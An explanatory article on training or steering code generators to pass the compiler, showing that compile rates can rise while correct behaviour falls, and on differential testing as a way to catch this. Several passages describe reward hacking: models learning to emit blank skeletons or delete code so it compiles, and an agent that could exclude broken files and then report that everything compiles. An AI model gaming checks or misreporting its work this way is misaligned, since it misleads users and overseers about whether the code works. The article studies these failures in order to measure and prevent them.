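# Code generators optimised to compile, and the behavioural errors this can hide

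## What a compiler checks, and what it means to optimise for it

A code generator is software that writes programs, either from a description in ordinary language or by translating a program from another programming language. Most code generators today are large language models (LLMs), which write text one short fragment, or token, at a time. In languages such as C, Java and Rust, a program cannot run until a compiler has turned it into machine instructions, and the compiler first checks that the program follows the rules of the language. Developers often measure how much of a generator's output passes this check, and some train or steer the generator to raise that share. A generator can get better at writing programs that compile without getting better at writing programs that do what the user wanted, and it can even get worse at that.

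### What acceptance guarantees

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) models a compiler as a function that takes text and returns a yes-or-no verdict and an error message, which is empty when the verdict is yes. Compilers do much else, but programmers commonly use "compiling" to mean only this check. A type checker, such as the one for TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with stricter rules), does the same job.

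A compiler partly checks grammar, such as whether brackets close and statements end properly. Most of the difficulty lies in types, the labels that record whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished TypeScript function that should decide whether some text represents an integer. The function has converted the text to a number called `num` and is about to call `parseInt`, which expects text. The type checker rejects three grammatical continuations: writing `number` instead of `num`, because nothing has that name; calling `num` as if it were a function; and passing `num` to `parseInt` without converting it back to text. In the paper's tests on open-weight models, failed type checks accounted for 94% of compile errors on average and grammar for 6%.

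The rules vary between languages. *Lost in Translation* (2023) points out that Go rejects a program that imports a library and never uses it; other languages allow this. Rust is stricter than most, since its compiler also tracks which parts of a program may read or change a piece of memory at a given moment. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues show a Rust function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header from the message, and then reads through the reference. The compiler rejects this function, and copying the header before deleting it fixes the error.

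A program must compile before it can run and pass any test of behaviour. But compiling guarantees much less than a newcomer might expect, even in Rust. *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a page of the Rust reference manual, lists behaviour that the compiler does not treat as unsafe but that a programmer may well find wrong: deadlocks (parts of a program waiting on each other forever), memory leaks, arithmetic overflow, and logic errors that lead to incorrect results. A similar list in Rust's *what unsafe does* includes "Delete the production database". These errors can pass because the compiler receives the program but no statement of the task, so it has nothing to compare the program's behaviour with.

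### One function, two translations

Take a Python function that halves a whole number, and two translations of it into Rust:

```
# Python
def half(n):
    return n // 2

// Rust, translation A
fn half(n: i64) -> i64 { n / 2 }

// Rust, translation B
fn half(n: i64) -> i64 { n.div_euclid(2) }
```

Both translations compile, and all three functions return 2 for an input of 5. For −5, the original returns −3 because Python's `//` rounds down, a choice that Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, defended on mathematical grounds. Translation A returns −2 because Rust's `/` rounds towards zero on integers, as the Rust documentation specifies. Translation B rounds down when the divisor is positive, so it returns −3 like the original.

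Both take an integer and return an integer, so no type rule separates them. Translation A is also right for every positive number and every even negative one, so careless tests would pass it too. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar error that occurs in practice with the remainder operator `%`, which follows the sign of the divisor in Python and the sign of the dividend in Java and C. The translated code runs without raising an error but gives wrong output.

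### Oracles, proxies and Goodhart's law

In software research, an oracle is any procedure for determining whether a program is right or wrong. A compiler is an oracle for the rules of the language, and a test suite is an oracle for behaviour. In a translation task, the original program is also an oracle for behaviour, because developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results (differential testing). When developers want correct behaviour but optimise for successful compilation, they are using compilation as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about.

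Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. If nobody has selected the programs for compiling, a high compile rate is some evidence that the generator is capable, because the skill that avoids type errors probably helps with the logic too. Once compiling is the target, anything that gets a program accepted counts as success, including tricks that don't require that skill.

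*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write web apps and, in one run, rewarded it only for satisfying the compiler and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious code). The compile rate rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to produce a minimal, well-formed skeleton with degenerate content, so the app compiled and showed a blank page. A second model judged the apps' quality from screenshots, which is a looser measure than a test of behaviour but is unlikely to misjudge a blank page.

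### Why developers choose the compiler anyway

Compiler feedback is attractive because it is easy to obtain. Yang and colleagues describe compiler and linter signals as "essentially free", whereas a judgement from another language model adds a model call for each program. Tests take more work, because somebody has to write them and they need a complete program and a working environment to run in. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, preferred the compiler for these reasons. Their method needs a body of code and a tool that analyses programs without running them, so it works before any tests exist. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, had no executable tests for the 150 JavaScript programs they converted to TypeScript, and judged the results with a type checker and a linter.

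The compiler's verdict is also exact. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists compilation among the signals that come from deterministic tools and do not depend on any model, while a learned judge's scores may drift as models change. A rejection also comes with an explanation. If a program calls a method named `append` on an object that has none, a Java compiler will likely point to the call. Jain and colleagues concede that this does not settle whether the method or the object's type is the mistake, but it narrows the search, which a bare "wrong output" from a test would not do.

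Compiling is still not the better target where tests are available. For translation between programming languages, Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on the results of running the code whenever its behaviour can be tested.

### Ways of optimising for compilation

The most far-reaching option is to change the model itself by reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. A compile-only reward depends only on whether the output compiles. Jain and colleagues rejected that design after a thought experiment, noting that "many ridiculous programs compile" and that a model could avoid errors by ending the program at once. They added a second model that tries to tell the generated program from a reference solution. *RLPF* (2026) describes a graded reward that accounts for compiling, running and correctness,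 then ranks the correct programs by speed. Under a compile-only reward, any tests of behaviour come after training, too late to influence what the model learned. Training also alters the model's output on every task, so the model can start to fail tasks it previously solved.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model. The developer draws up to N drafts and keeps the first that compiles. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 200 C programs to be translated into Rust, the share that compiled rose from 15.5% with one draft to 44.5% with 32. On 100 JavaScript programs, it stayed at 7.0% however many drafts they drew. The after-the-fact check covers only the draft that was kept, so if the third draft compiles but is wrong, nobody finds out that the fifth would have been right. The procedure never discards a correct first draft, because a correct draft compiles and the search stops there.

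Much the same is true of repair, in which the developer returns the error message to the model and asks for another attempt. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two difficult Rust tasks and found that this feedback cut the average share of outputs with compile errors from 65.9% to 20.7%. The loop ends once the code compiles, even if it still behaves incorrectly, and deleting the code that caused an error can make the program compile just as fixing it can. Repair may also improve behaviour. *HELIOS* (2026), a study of decompilation (recovering source code from machine code), suggests that fixing a compile error often makes a model reconsider the surrounding logic.

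Checking can also start before the program is complete. In constrained decoding, the system blocks any token that would make a valid program impossible. Mündler and colleagues used this to more than halve compile errors when models wrote or translated TypeScript, though functional correctness rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. Blocking tokens can also lead a model to write odd code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues explain that, in the Rust function with the deleted header, the system would intervene only at the full stop after the variable name `tag`, too late to revise the faulty line above. The model would have to continue with a longer name that it has not yet defined. Their own method sends the model an error message about the unfinished program and lets it start again.

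Zhou and colleagues check the generated code at the ends of statements, blocks and functions, and roll it back when a check fails. These rollbacks occasionally discarded code that had already passed. In their C-to-Rust experiments, only the Rust compiler guides generation. They compare only the finished translation with the original C program, to verify that the gains in compiling "do not mask semantic regressions".

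### The gap and the change

Examining that worry requires two rates. The compile-pass rate is the share of all tasks for which the generated program compiles, and the functional success rate is the share for which it compiles and passes every behavioural test. The compile-to-behaviour gap is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points. Conditional correctness is the share of compiling programs that pass every behavioural test, calculated by dividing the second rate by the first.

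Suppose a baseline generator attempts 100 tasks, and its code compiles for 70 and is correct for 20. After optimisation, its code compiles for 90 and is correct for 18. The last column of the table shows a different outcome, in which the optimised generator's code also compiles for 90 tasks but is correct for 25.

| | Baseline | Optimised | Optimised, other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-pass rate | 70% | 90% | 90% |
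| Functional success rate | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| Compile-to-behaviour gap | 50 points | 72 points | 65 points |
| Conditional correctness | 20/70 = 28.6% | 18/90 = 20.0% | 25/90 = 27.8% |
| Net change in functional success | – | −2 points | +5 points |

The baseline has a gap of 50 points before any optimisation, so a large gap is not by itself evidence that optimisation did harm. A growing gap is not sufficient evidence either. In the last column, the gap widens by 15 points and conditional correctness falls slightly, yet the user gets five more working programs. Conditional correctness could fall to 22.2% (20 out of 90) before the optimised generator did worse than the baseline. Whether optimisation did harm depends on the net change in working programs, which can only be measured against a baseline tested on the same tasks.

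Published results show the same pattern. On C-to-Rust translation with the model Claude Opus 4.8, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues report compile errors in 51.8% of outputs without feedback, 7.5% with repair after generation and 2.6% with checks added during generation. Functional correctness under the same three conditions was 32.0%, 61.0% and 62.3%. From the first condition to the last, the share of working programs nearly doubled, but the gap between the compilation rate and the correctness rate more than doubled, from 16.2 points to 35.1. In *HELIOS*, compiler feedback to Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the compilation rate on one benchmark from 85.2% to 94.9% and correctness from 49.2% to 53.2%, widening the gap by 5.7 points.

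The net change can itself be misleading, because new successes can offset semantic regressions. A semantic regression is a task that the baseline got right and the optimised generator gets wrong, whether or not the new output compiles. In the example with 18 successes, the fall from 20 could mean two regressions and no new successes, ten regressions and eight new successes, or even 20 regressions and 18 new successes. Distinguishing these cases requires the results for each task.

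## Theory: when selecting for compilation helps and when it harms

A program has to compile before it can be correct, so the chance that a generator gets a task right is a product of two chances:

```
P(correct) = P(compiles) × P(correct given compiles)
```

Over a set of tasks, the functional success rate is the compile-pass rate multiplied by conditional correctness, the share of compiling programs that behave correctly. Optimising for compilation raises the compile-pass rate. If conditional correctness falls by the same factor, functional success stays the same, and if it falls by more, the user gets fewer working programs. For example, if the compile-pass rate doubles from 40% to 80% while conditional correctness drops from 50% to 25%, functional success stays at 20%. If conditional correctness drops to 20%, functional success falls to 16%.

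The equation holds for every generator, so we can't predict the outcome from it alone. The outcome depends on which programs the optimisation changes. If it replaces only programs that the compiler rejected, functional success cannot fall, because none of those programs was correct. This is true even if most of the replacements are bad and conditional correctness drops. Functional success falls only if the optimisation breaks more correct programs than it adds. Training can break correct programs, but filtering finished drafts never does.

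### Drawing drafts until one compiles

In best-of-N sampling, the developer keeps the first draft that compiles. Take a single task, and assume that the model writes each draft independently of the others. A draft is correct with probability p, and a wrong draft compiles with probability f. The chance that a draft compiles is therefore p + (1 − p)f, of which correct drafts contribute p. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that an accepted draft is correct:

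```
P(correct given accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)
```

The number of drafts does not appear in this formula, so a draft accepted on the tenth attempt is just as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the developer gets an accepted draft.

Let p be 0.1 and f be 0.7. Out of 100 first drafts, 10 are correct, 63 are wrong but compile, and the compiler rejects 27. An accepted draft is correct with probability 10/73, or about 0.137. The table shows what happens as the developer allows more attempts.

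| Maximum drafts | Compile-pass rate | Functional success rate | Compile-to-behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 10.0% | 63.0 points |
| 2 | 92.7% | 12.7% | 80.0 points |
| 3 | 98.0% | 13.4% | 84.6 points |
| 5 | 99.9% | 13.7% | 86.2 points |
| No limit | 100% | 13.7% | 86.3 points |

The second draft adds 2.7 points of functional success, the third adds 0.7, and drafts after the fifth add almost nothing. Filtering independent drafts on one task can't lower correctness, because the formula divides by the compile rate, which is never above 1. It can multiply correctness by at most 1.37 here, which is 1 divided by the compile rate.

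The filter helps more when f, the share of wrong drafts that compile, is smaller. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by 1/f, so with f at 0.7 the odds improve only from 1:9 to 1:6.3. With the same p but f at 0.05, an accepted draft would be correct 69% of the time. For a mistake like rounding −5 divided by 2 in the wrong direction, f is 1, so acceptance doesn't change the odds.

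Even otherwise harmless filtering adds wrong programs that compile, which the functional success rate doesn't measure. With unlimited attempts, the 27 drafts in every 100 that fail to compile are replaced by about 4 correct programs and 23 wrong ones that compile. A developer will see a compile error but may miss a bug in a program that compiles. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the net loss per 100 tasks rises from the value of 53 correct programs with one draft per task to about 73 with unlimited drafts.

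### The same ceiling with unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this ceiling for a stricter filter, unit tests, which run a program on a few chosen inputs. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing drafts until one passed. Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered drafts with the original tests, then checked whether the accepted drafts were correct with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model, they generated at least 200 drafts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

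Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning drafts that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One such draft was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The false-positive rate fell almost linearly as a model's single-draft accuracy rose, and tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. Some models could not have matched GPT-4o however many drafts they wrote, because GPT-4o's first draft was correct more often than their drafts that passed the original tests.

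The researchers also penalised false positives. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no accepted draft scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the scoring did not penalise the use of computation. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

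The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts in these experiments because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks yield an accepted draft early, so late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common. This is consistent with the formula, which describes a single task.

The same thing can happen with a compiler. Suppose that on half of the tasks 90% of drafts compile and 80% are correct, while on the other half 30% compile and 1% are correct. With one draft per task, the compile-pass rate is 60% and functional success is 40.5%. With unlimited drafts, the rates are 100% and 46.1%. Conditional correctness falls from 67.5% to 46.1%, and the gap between the compile-pass rate and functional success grows from 19.5 to 53.9 points, even though filtering does not reduce functional success on any task.

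The models in the study date from 2024 and earlier, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The ceiling still applies because it follows from arithmetic. If a compiler replaces the tests, the ceiling can only stay the same or fall, because every program that passes its tests has also compiled, but many programs that compile fail their tests.

### Training that stays close to the original model

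Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to write each program. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Training then tries to maximise

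```
average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)
```

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

```
new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof. After rearranging, the objective is a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest only when the trained model matches that distribution.

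Suppose the reward is 1 if a program compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The formula then multiplies the probability of every compiling program by the same number, whatever the program does. If the original model was three times as likely to write one compiling program as another, the trained model still is. So on any given task, conditional correctness doesn't change, and all the improvement comes from a higher compile rate.

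With the earlier numbers (10% of drafts correct, 73% compiling) and β set to 0.5, the optimum has a compile rate of 95.2% and a functional success rate of 13.0%. As β shrinks towards zero, functional success approaches 13.7%, the same ceiling as for resampling. In that limit, both methods target the original model's distribution with all non-compiling programs removed. More generally, Korbak and colleagues treat discarding unacceptable outputs as another way to sample from such a target.

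This is reassuring only as far as real training gets near the optimum. The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every program on every task separately. Korbak and colleagues note that a real model may be unable to reproduce the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters. The same parameters also serve all tasks, so an adjustment that fixes a type error in one program can introduce an error into another that was correct.

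According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties also often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. At the same distance, the penalty increased the proxy reward but not the reward developers actually wanted.

### Training without the penalty

Without the penalty, the objective is just the compile rate, so every model whose output always compiles gets the maximum score. These include a flawless translator, a model that answers every request with the same empty program, and the original model with its non-compiling outputs removed.

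Korbak and colleagues warn that maximising reward alone makes a model collapse onto its highest-scoring outputs, and they list code generation among the tasks where researchers have observed such degeneration. Collapse need not be bad, since somebody who wants a program translated may need only one good version. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument for translation and summarisation. But a compile-only reward gives the top score to an enormous number of programs, most of them useless for the task. Which ones the model settles on depends on what the original model tends to write, which drafts happen to come up in training, and how far a habit learned on one task carries over to others.

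Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for each step of this process. They call any measurable property of an output a trait. For code, one trait might be that the program leaves out part of what it should contain. Let w be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an output. Then

```
change in the average trait = covariance of w and the trait
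```

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. This simple form covers traits that depend only on the prompt and the output. A trait becomes more common if the outputs that training makes more likely tend to have it, even if the reward doesn't directly depend on the trait. Under a compile-only reward, leaving out code should therefore become more common if shortened programs compile more often than complete ones. They often will, because leaving out a line also leaves out any type error in it.

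Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy problem with 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each, and no KL penalty. A trait that the reward ignored spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread, so a trait must appear at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

They also trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the training hints were right at least half the time, some runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. This happened in one of three runs with hints that were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. The same model answered 99% of the questions correctly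 when trained without hints, so it was able to learn the arithmetic rather than rely on hints. Even with the same reward, runs that differed only in their random seed could learn different strategies.

The Price equation accounts for each change but does not predict the whole course of training. A compile-only reward would favour a trick like leaving out code over a real skill like translating C pointers into valid Rust, because it can reinforce the trick more often. Leaving out the difficult function helps the output compile on nearly every task, so nearly every batch of training can reinforce it, whereas the pointer skill is reinforced only when programs that use pointers come up.

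A simplified calculation shows roughly how fast selecting for compilation can spread the habit of leaving out code. Suppose a generator leaves out the hard parts on 1% of tasks, and the resulting programs always compile and are always wrong. Its complete attempts compile 70% of the time and are correct 20% of the time. Each round of training uses new tasks and weights each kind of output by how often it compiles, while the complete attempts get no better. The odds of leaving out code grow by a factor of about 1.43 per round, so incomplete programs make up half of all outputs after 13 rounds and 99% after 26. By then, the compile-pass rate has risen from 70.3% to 99.7%, and functional success has fallen from 19.8% to 0.2%. If the same probabilities held on every task, the ideal optimum with a KL penalty would raise the share of incomplete programs only from 1% to 1.4%.

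Real training usually favours the trick less than this, because it also teaches the model to write complete programs that compile. Once 95% of complete attempts compile, the odds of the trick grow by only about 5% per round. The outcome depends on whether the model gets good enough at writing complete programs before the trick becomes dominant. At least one model trained on whether its code compiled did learn to delete code.

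*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of a related habit, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward. In the toy model, more diverse training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If that carries over to code, adding more kinds of programs to a compile-only training set would not remove the deletion habit and could strengthen it. The model's starting point also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the result, and names "rich-get-richer dynamics" as one of its main ideas.

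*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Apollo Research wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they verified the framework in experiments across training pipelines and models.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. For code, a developer could penalise missing functions. The penalty only works for tricks that the developer has anticipated and can detect.

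### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These categories were not designed for compilers, and some fit better than others.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Best-of-N sampling is a clear case. In the example with p at 0.1, 86% of the accepted programs are wrong because wrong programs often compile. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. The formula for accepted drafts applies Bayes' rule, so the developer can use it to judge how far to trust an accepted program, but it doesn't make any more of the programs correct.

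In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range where the correlation held. The web-app generator from Yang and colleagues left the range of ordinary programs when it learned to write skeletons that show a blank page. Extremal Goodhart describes training much better than filtering. A compiler's result has no extreme values, so a filter that stops at the first accepted draft doesn't select for unusually "compilable" programs, and its drafts all come from the model's ordinary output.

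In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the relationship between them as non-causal. For example, a programmer's skill leads to both fewer type errors and better logic. A TypeScript generator can remove type errors without improving the logic by labelling a value `any`, which switches off most type checking for that value. Compilation does not fit this category neatly, though, because a program must also compile to be correct. If a program is right except for a missing import, adding the import makes it both compile and work.

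*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and says the two should look alike in its experiments. In its example, longer answers may be better on average because they are more informative, but making an answer longer does not improve it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires something that actively games the measure. A plain code generator fits this description poorly because it only returns text. If it has learned to leave out code, selection by the reward is enough to explain the habit, without any intention to deceive the compiler. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says adversarial Goodhart was unlikely in its experiments because the models were not powerful enough, but warns that later models might be. The category better fits a coding agent that can edit a project's files. Such an agent could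 exclude a broken file from the build, or relax the settings that turn warnings into errors, and then report that everything compiles.

The four categories describe how a proxy fails but not how badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Resampling on one task behaves like the weak form, since correctness rises a little and then stops. Training without a penalty can produce the strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by extreme amounts. That result does not transfer directly to a single program, because whether it compiles and whether it is correct are yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot diverge by extreme amounts.

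### When compiling is the bottleneck

Compiling can still be a sensible target. A program must compile to be correct, so if only 5% of a generator's programs compile, at most 5% are correct, however good the logic in the others. Suppose that on one task 5% of drafts compile and 4% are correct. Filtering out the drafts that don't compile then raises the chance of a correct program from 4% to as much as 80%, although the developer needs about 60 drafts for a 95% chance that at least one compiles. With a compile rate of 73%, as in the earlier example, filtering could improve correctness by at most 37% in relative terms.

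Selecting for compilation works best when most drafts have the right logic but break a rule of the language, for example by omitting a type conversion. A low compile rate alone does not mean that selection will help much. If 5% of drafts compile but only one in 50 of those is correct, keeping only the drafts that compile raises the success rate from 0.1% to 2%.

The Claude Opus 4.8 results from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues look like such a case. Compiler feedback roughly doubled the compile-pass rate for C-to-Rust translation, while conditional correctness fell only from 66.4% to 64.0%. For every 100 additional programs that compiled, there were about 62 additional correct ones. In the *HELIOS* results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where most of the output already compiled, the figure was about 41. Both figures are net, so they may hide semantic regressions, which Zhou and colleagues looked for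 task by task in their C-to-Rust study.

Compiling can also be a useful early target in training. If almost nothing compiles, a reward for passing tests is almost always zero, and the model has few successes to learn from. A reward for compiling separates some outputs from others. This advantage fades as the compile rate rises. Once 95% of programs compile, getting the rest to compile can increase functional success by only about 5% in relative terms, unless the share of compiling programs that are correct also rises.

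## How differential testing finds behavioural errors

Counting semantic regressions requires judging how each program behaves. Hand-written tests can do this, but whoever writes them has to state the right output for each input, which is easy to get wrong. Kästner (2017), in *Differential Testing for Variational Analyses*, reused test cases from two other projects and found that some contained wrong answers. Differential testing instead takes the answers from an existing program, such as the original in a translation task, and treats any difference as a possible error.

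McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes the method from experience at the computer maker Digital, where testers gave the same randomly generated programs to several C compilers and looked for differences in the results. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits Davis and Weyuker with the earlier idea of checking a program against a second, independently written version. McKeeman also recommended the method to developers replacing an old compiler with a new one that must duplicate its behaviour, who are in much the same position as someone translating C into Rust.

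### Step by step

The tester first chooses a reference program. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) used original C functions as the reference for decompiled ones. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) used the original C programs as the reference for published Rust translations. A program generated from a plain-language description has no original, so the tester needs a trusted solution to the same task.

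Next, the tester builds both versions and writes a harness, a small program that passes them the same inputs and records what they produce. The build settings can affect the result. In Rust, an addition that exceeds the range of its type stops the program in a debug build but by default wraps around in a release build. Hassnain therefore built each translation the way its developers did, then rechecked 88 of the errors in the other kind of build, where all but two still appeared.

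The tester then needs inputs, which a fuzzer produces automatically, typically by making random changes to earlier inputs and keeping the ones that reach new parts of the program. Liu and colleagues ran a fuzzer on each original function, then tested every decompiled version on the same resulting inputs. This treats all decompilers alike, but a fuzzer guided by the original can miss a branch that exists only in the decompiled version. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026), which tests translations of scientific programs, instead favours inputs that reach unexplored code in the translation.

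Boundary values complement random ones because errors often occur at zero, with an empty file or at the largest number a type can hold, and random inputs rarely include these cases. For whole-number arguments, Hassnain's scripts try both ends of the range, powers of two, and the numbers just above and below those powers. A third method, symbolic execution, derives inputs from the code itself. Whatever the method, the inputs should be held out of the generator's training and repair loop, because a model that has seen a failing test can repair the program for that test alone.

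The harness runs both versions on every input and compares everything an outside observer could see. For a function, this includes the return value and any data it writes to variables elsewhere in the program. For a complete program, Hassnain compares the printed output, error messages, exit code and written files. Some details differ even between correct versions, such as the memory addresses where data is stored, so Liu and colleagues mask addresses and exclude some areas of memory from the comparison.

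Finally, the tester re-runs the inputs that produced a difference, because a program that reads the clock or uninitialised memory may give different output on each run. For functions from real projects, Liu and colleagues count a difference only if it recurs in four re-runs of both versions. Hassnain also traces each remaining difference to its cause in the Rust code and counts the causes rather than the differences, since one bug can produce many differences.

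### A worked example: decode6

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with `decode6`, a C function from ExeBench, a collection often used to evaluate decompilers. The function takes a position number `v` in a grid and works out its column `x` and row `y`. The numbering runs through the grid in vertical bands six columns wide. The last band takes the remaining columns, so its width can differ. With clearer variable names, the calculation is:

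```
band = v / (6 * height);
last = (width - 4) / 6;
cols = 6;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    cols = width - 6 * last;
}
rest = v - band * height * 6;
x = band * 6 + rest % cols;
y = height - 1 - rest / cols;
```

Two LLM-based decompilers, SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile, each produced a version of the function that compiles and passes all ten supplied tests. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matches the original on only 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66.

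In the original, the formulas for `rest` and `x` use a constant 6, while `cols` changes for the last band. SK2Decompile's version uses `cols` in place of the 6, so it also miscalculates where the last band starts.

In a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, with bands of 6, 6 and 4 columns, position 100 lies in the last band, which starts at column 12, after 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 earlier positions. The remainder is 4, and the original returns column 12, row 6. The faulty version multiplies by 4 instead of 6, so it starts the band at column 8, calculates a remainder of 100 − 64 = 36, and returns column 8, row −2, which is outside the grid.

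LLM4Decompile's version replaces a division with a multiplication. The original checks whether `v / (6 * height)` is at least `last`, while LLM4Decompile's checks whether `v` is at least `last * height * 6`. For positive numbers the two conditions are mathematically the same, but a signed 64-bit integer cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. With `v` at 0, a width of 10¹⁰ and a height of 10⁹, the product should be about 10¹⁹, so it wraps around to a negative number. Zero is greater than that, so the function places the first position in the last band and returns a row of about −2 × 10¹⁸, where the original returns about 10⁹.

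The ten supplied tests use only arguments between 0 and 124. The 16 by 8 grid is also within that range, but none of the tests reaches the last band. Running every line of the function would not be enough to find the overflow, because it occurs in a condition that the function evaluates on every call.

The match rates describe behaviour on the generated inputs, not in ordinary use. SK2Decompile's error affects small grids that a caller could plausibly request, while the overflow in this example occurs only on grids with more than nine quintillion positions, which callers may never request.

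### When the comparison misleads

The C standard leaves the behaviour of some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array or exceeding the range of a signed integer. If the original program does this on some input, it has no defined output to preserve, so no output from a translation can be wrong. The overflow in `decode6` still counts as an error because only the decompiled version overflows, and the original is well defined on that input.

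Undefined behaviour is hard to spot because the program often keeps running and returns a plausible result. McKeeman's team regenerated every program that caused a disagreement, replacing each arithmetic operator with a function call. These functions checked for violations of the standard, and the team discarded any test in which they found one.

Under Hassnain's stricter rule, a difference counts only if the C program passes automated checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour on that input under two compilers. The program must also give the same results at three levels of optimisation, and whether the type `char` is signed or unsigned. Even so, Hassnain had to exclude two cases by hand, including a program that read leftover data from memory. A rule this strict can also understate practical harm. One translation of the Unix tool `uniq` crashes, but Hassnain does not count the crash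 because the C original performs an undefined pointer calculation on every input it reads, even though a user would see a working tool replaced by one that crashes.

Errors also go unnoticed if the harness doesn't check all of the output. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) describes a C function that decodes a character of text, returns its length and writes the character to a second variable. For one invalid sequence, the original writes the first byte, C2 in hexadecimal, while the machine translation writes a half-decoded value, 02. The library's own tests miss this because they check only the returned length when the text is invalid. Testers can disagree about such cases. Hassnain leaves out a decoding difference that Bai and Palit list for the same library, because it depends on whether `char` is signed.

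Many functions also make assumptions about their inputs. Hassnain ignored differences on inputs that break a condition stated in the original's name, comments or documentation, such as that a range's minimum must not exceed its maximum. One translator's own fuzzer does count differences on such ranges. When an assumption is unstated, the tester has to judge what callers will do. For one set of integer functions, Hassnain tested only arguments from 0 to 512 and set aside six functions that went wrong only on negative or larger numbers.

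Calculations with fractions need a tolerance, because correct versions can round differently. McKeeman's team printed only a few significant digits, and Hassnain allowed differences of about one part in a million in some tests. Ludwig and colleagues use the application's own check where it has one, and otherwise combine the differences across the whole output. Adding up the differences can make a serious error look smaller than harmless rounding. If a million values are each off by 0.000001, the total is 1, but if a single value is off by 0.5, the total is only 0.5. The largest difference is 0.000001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

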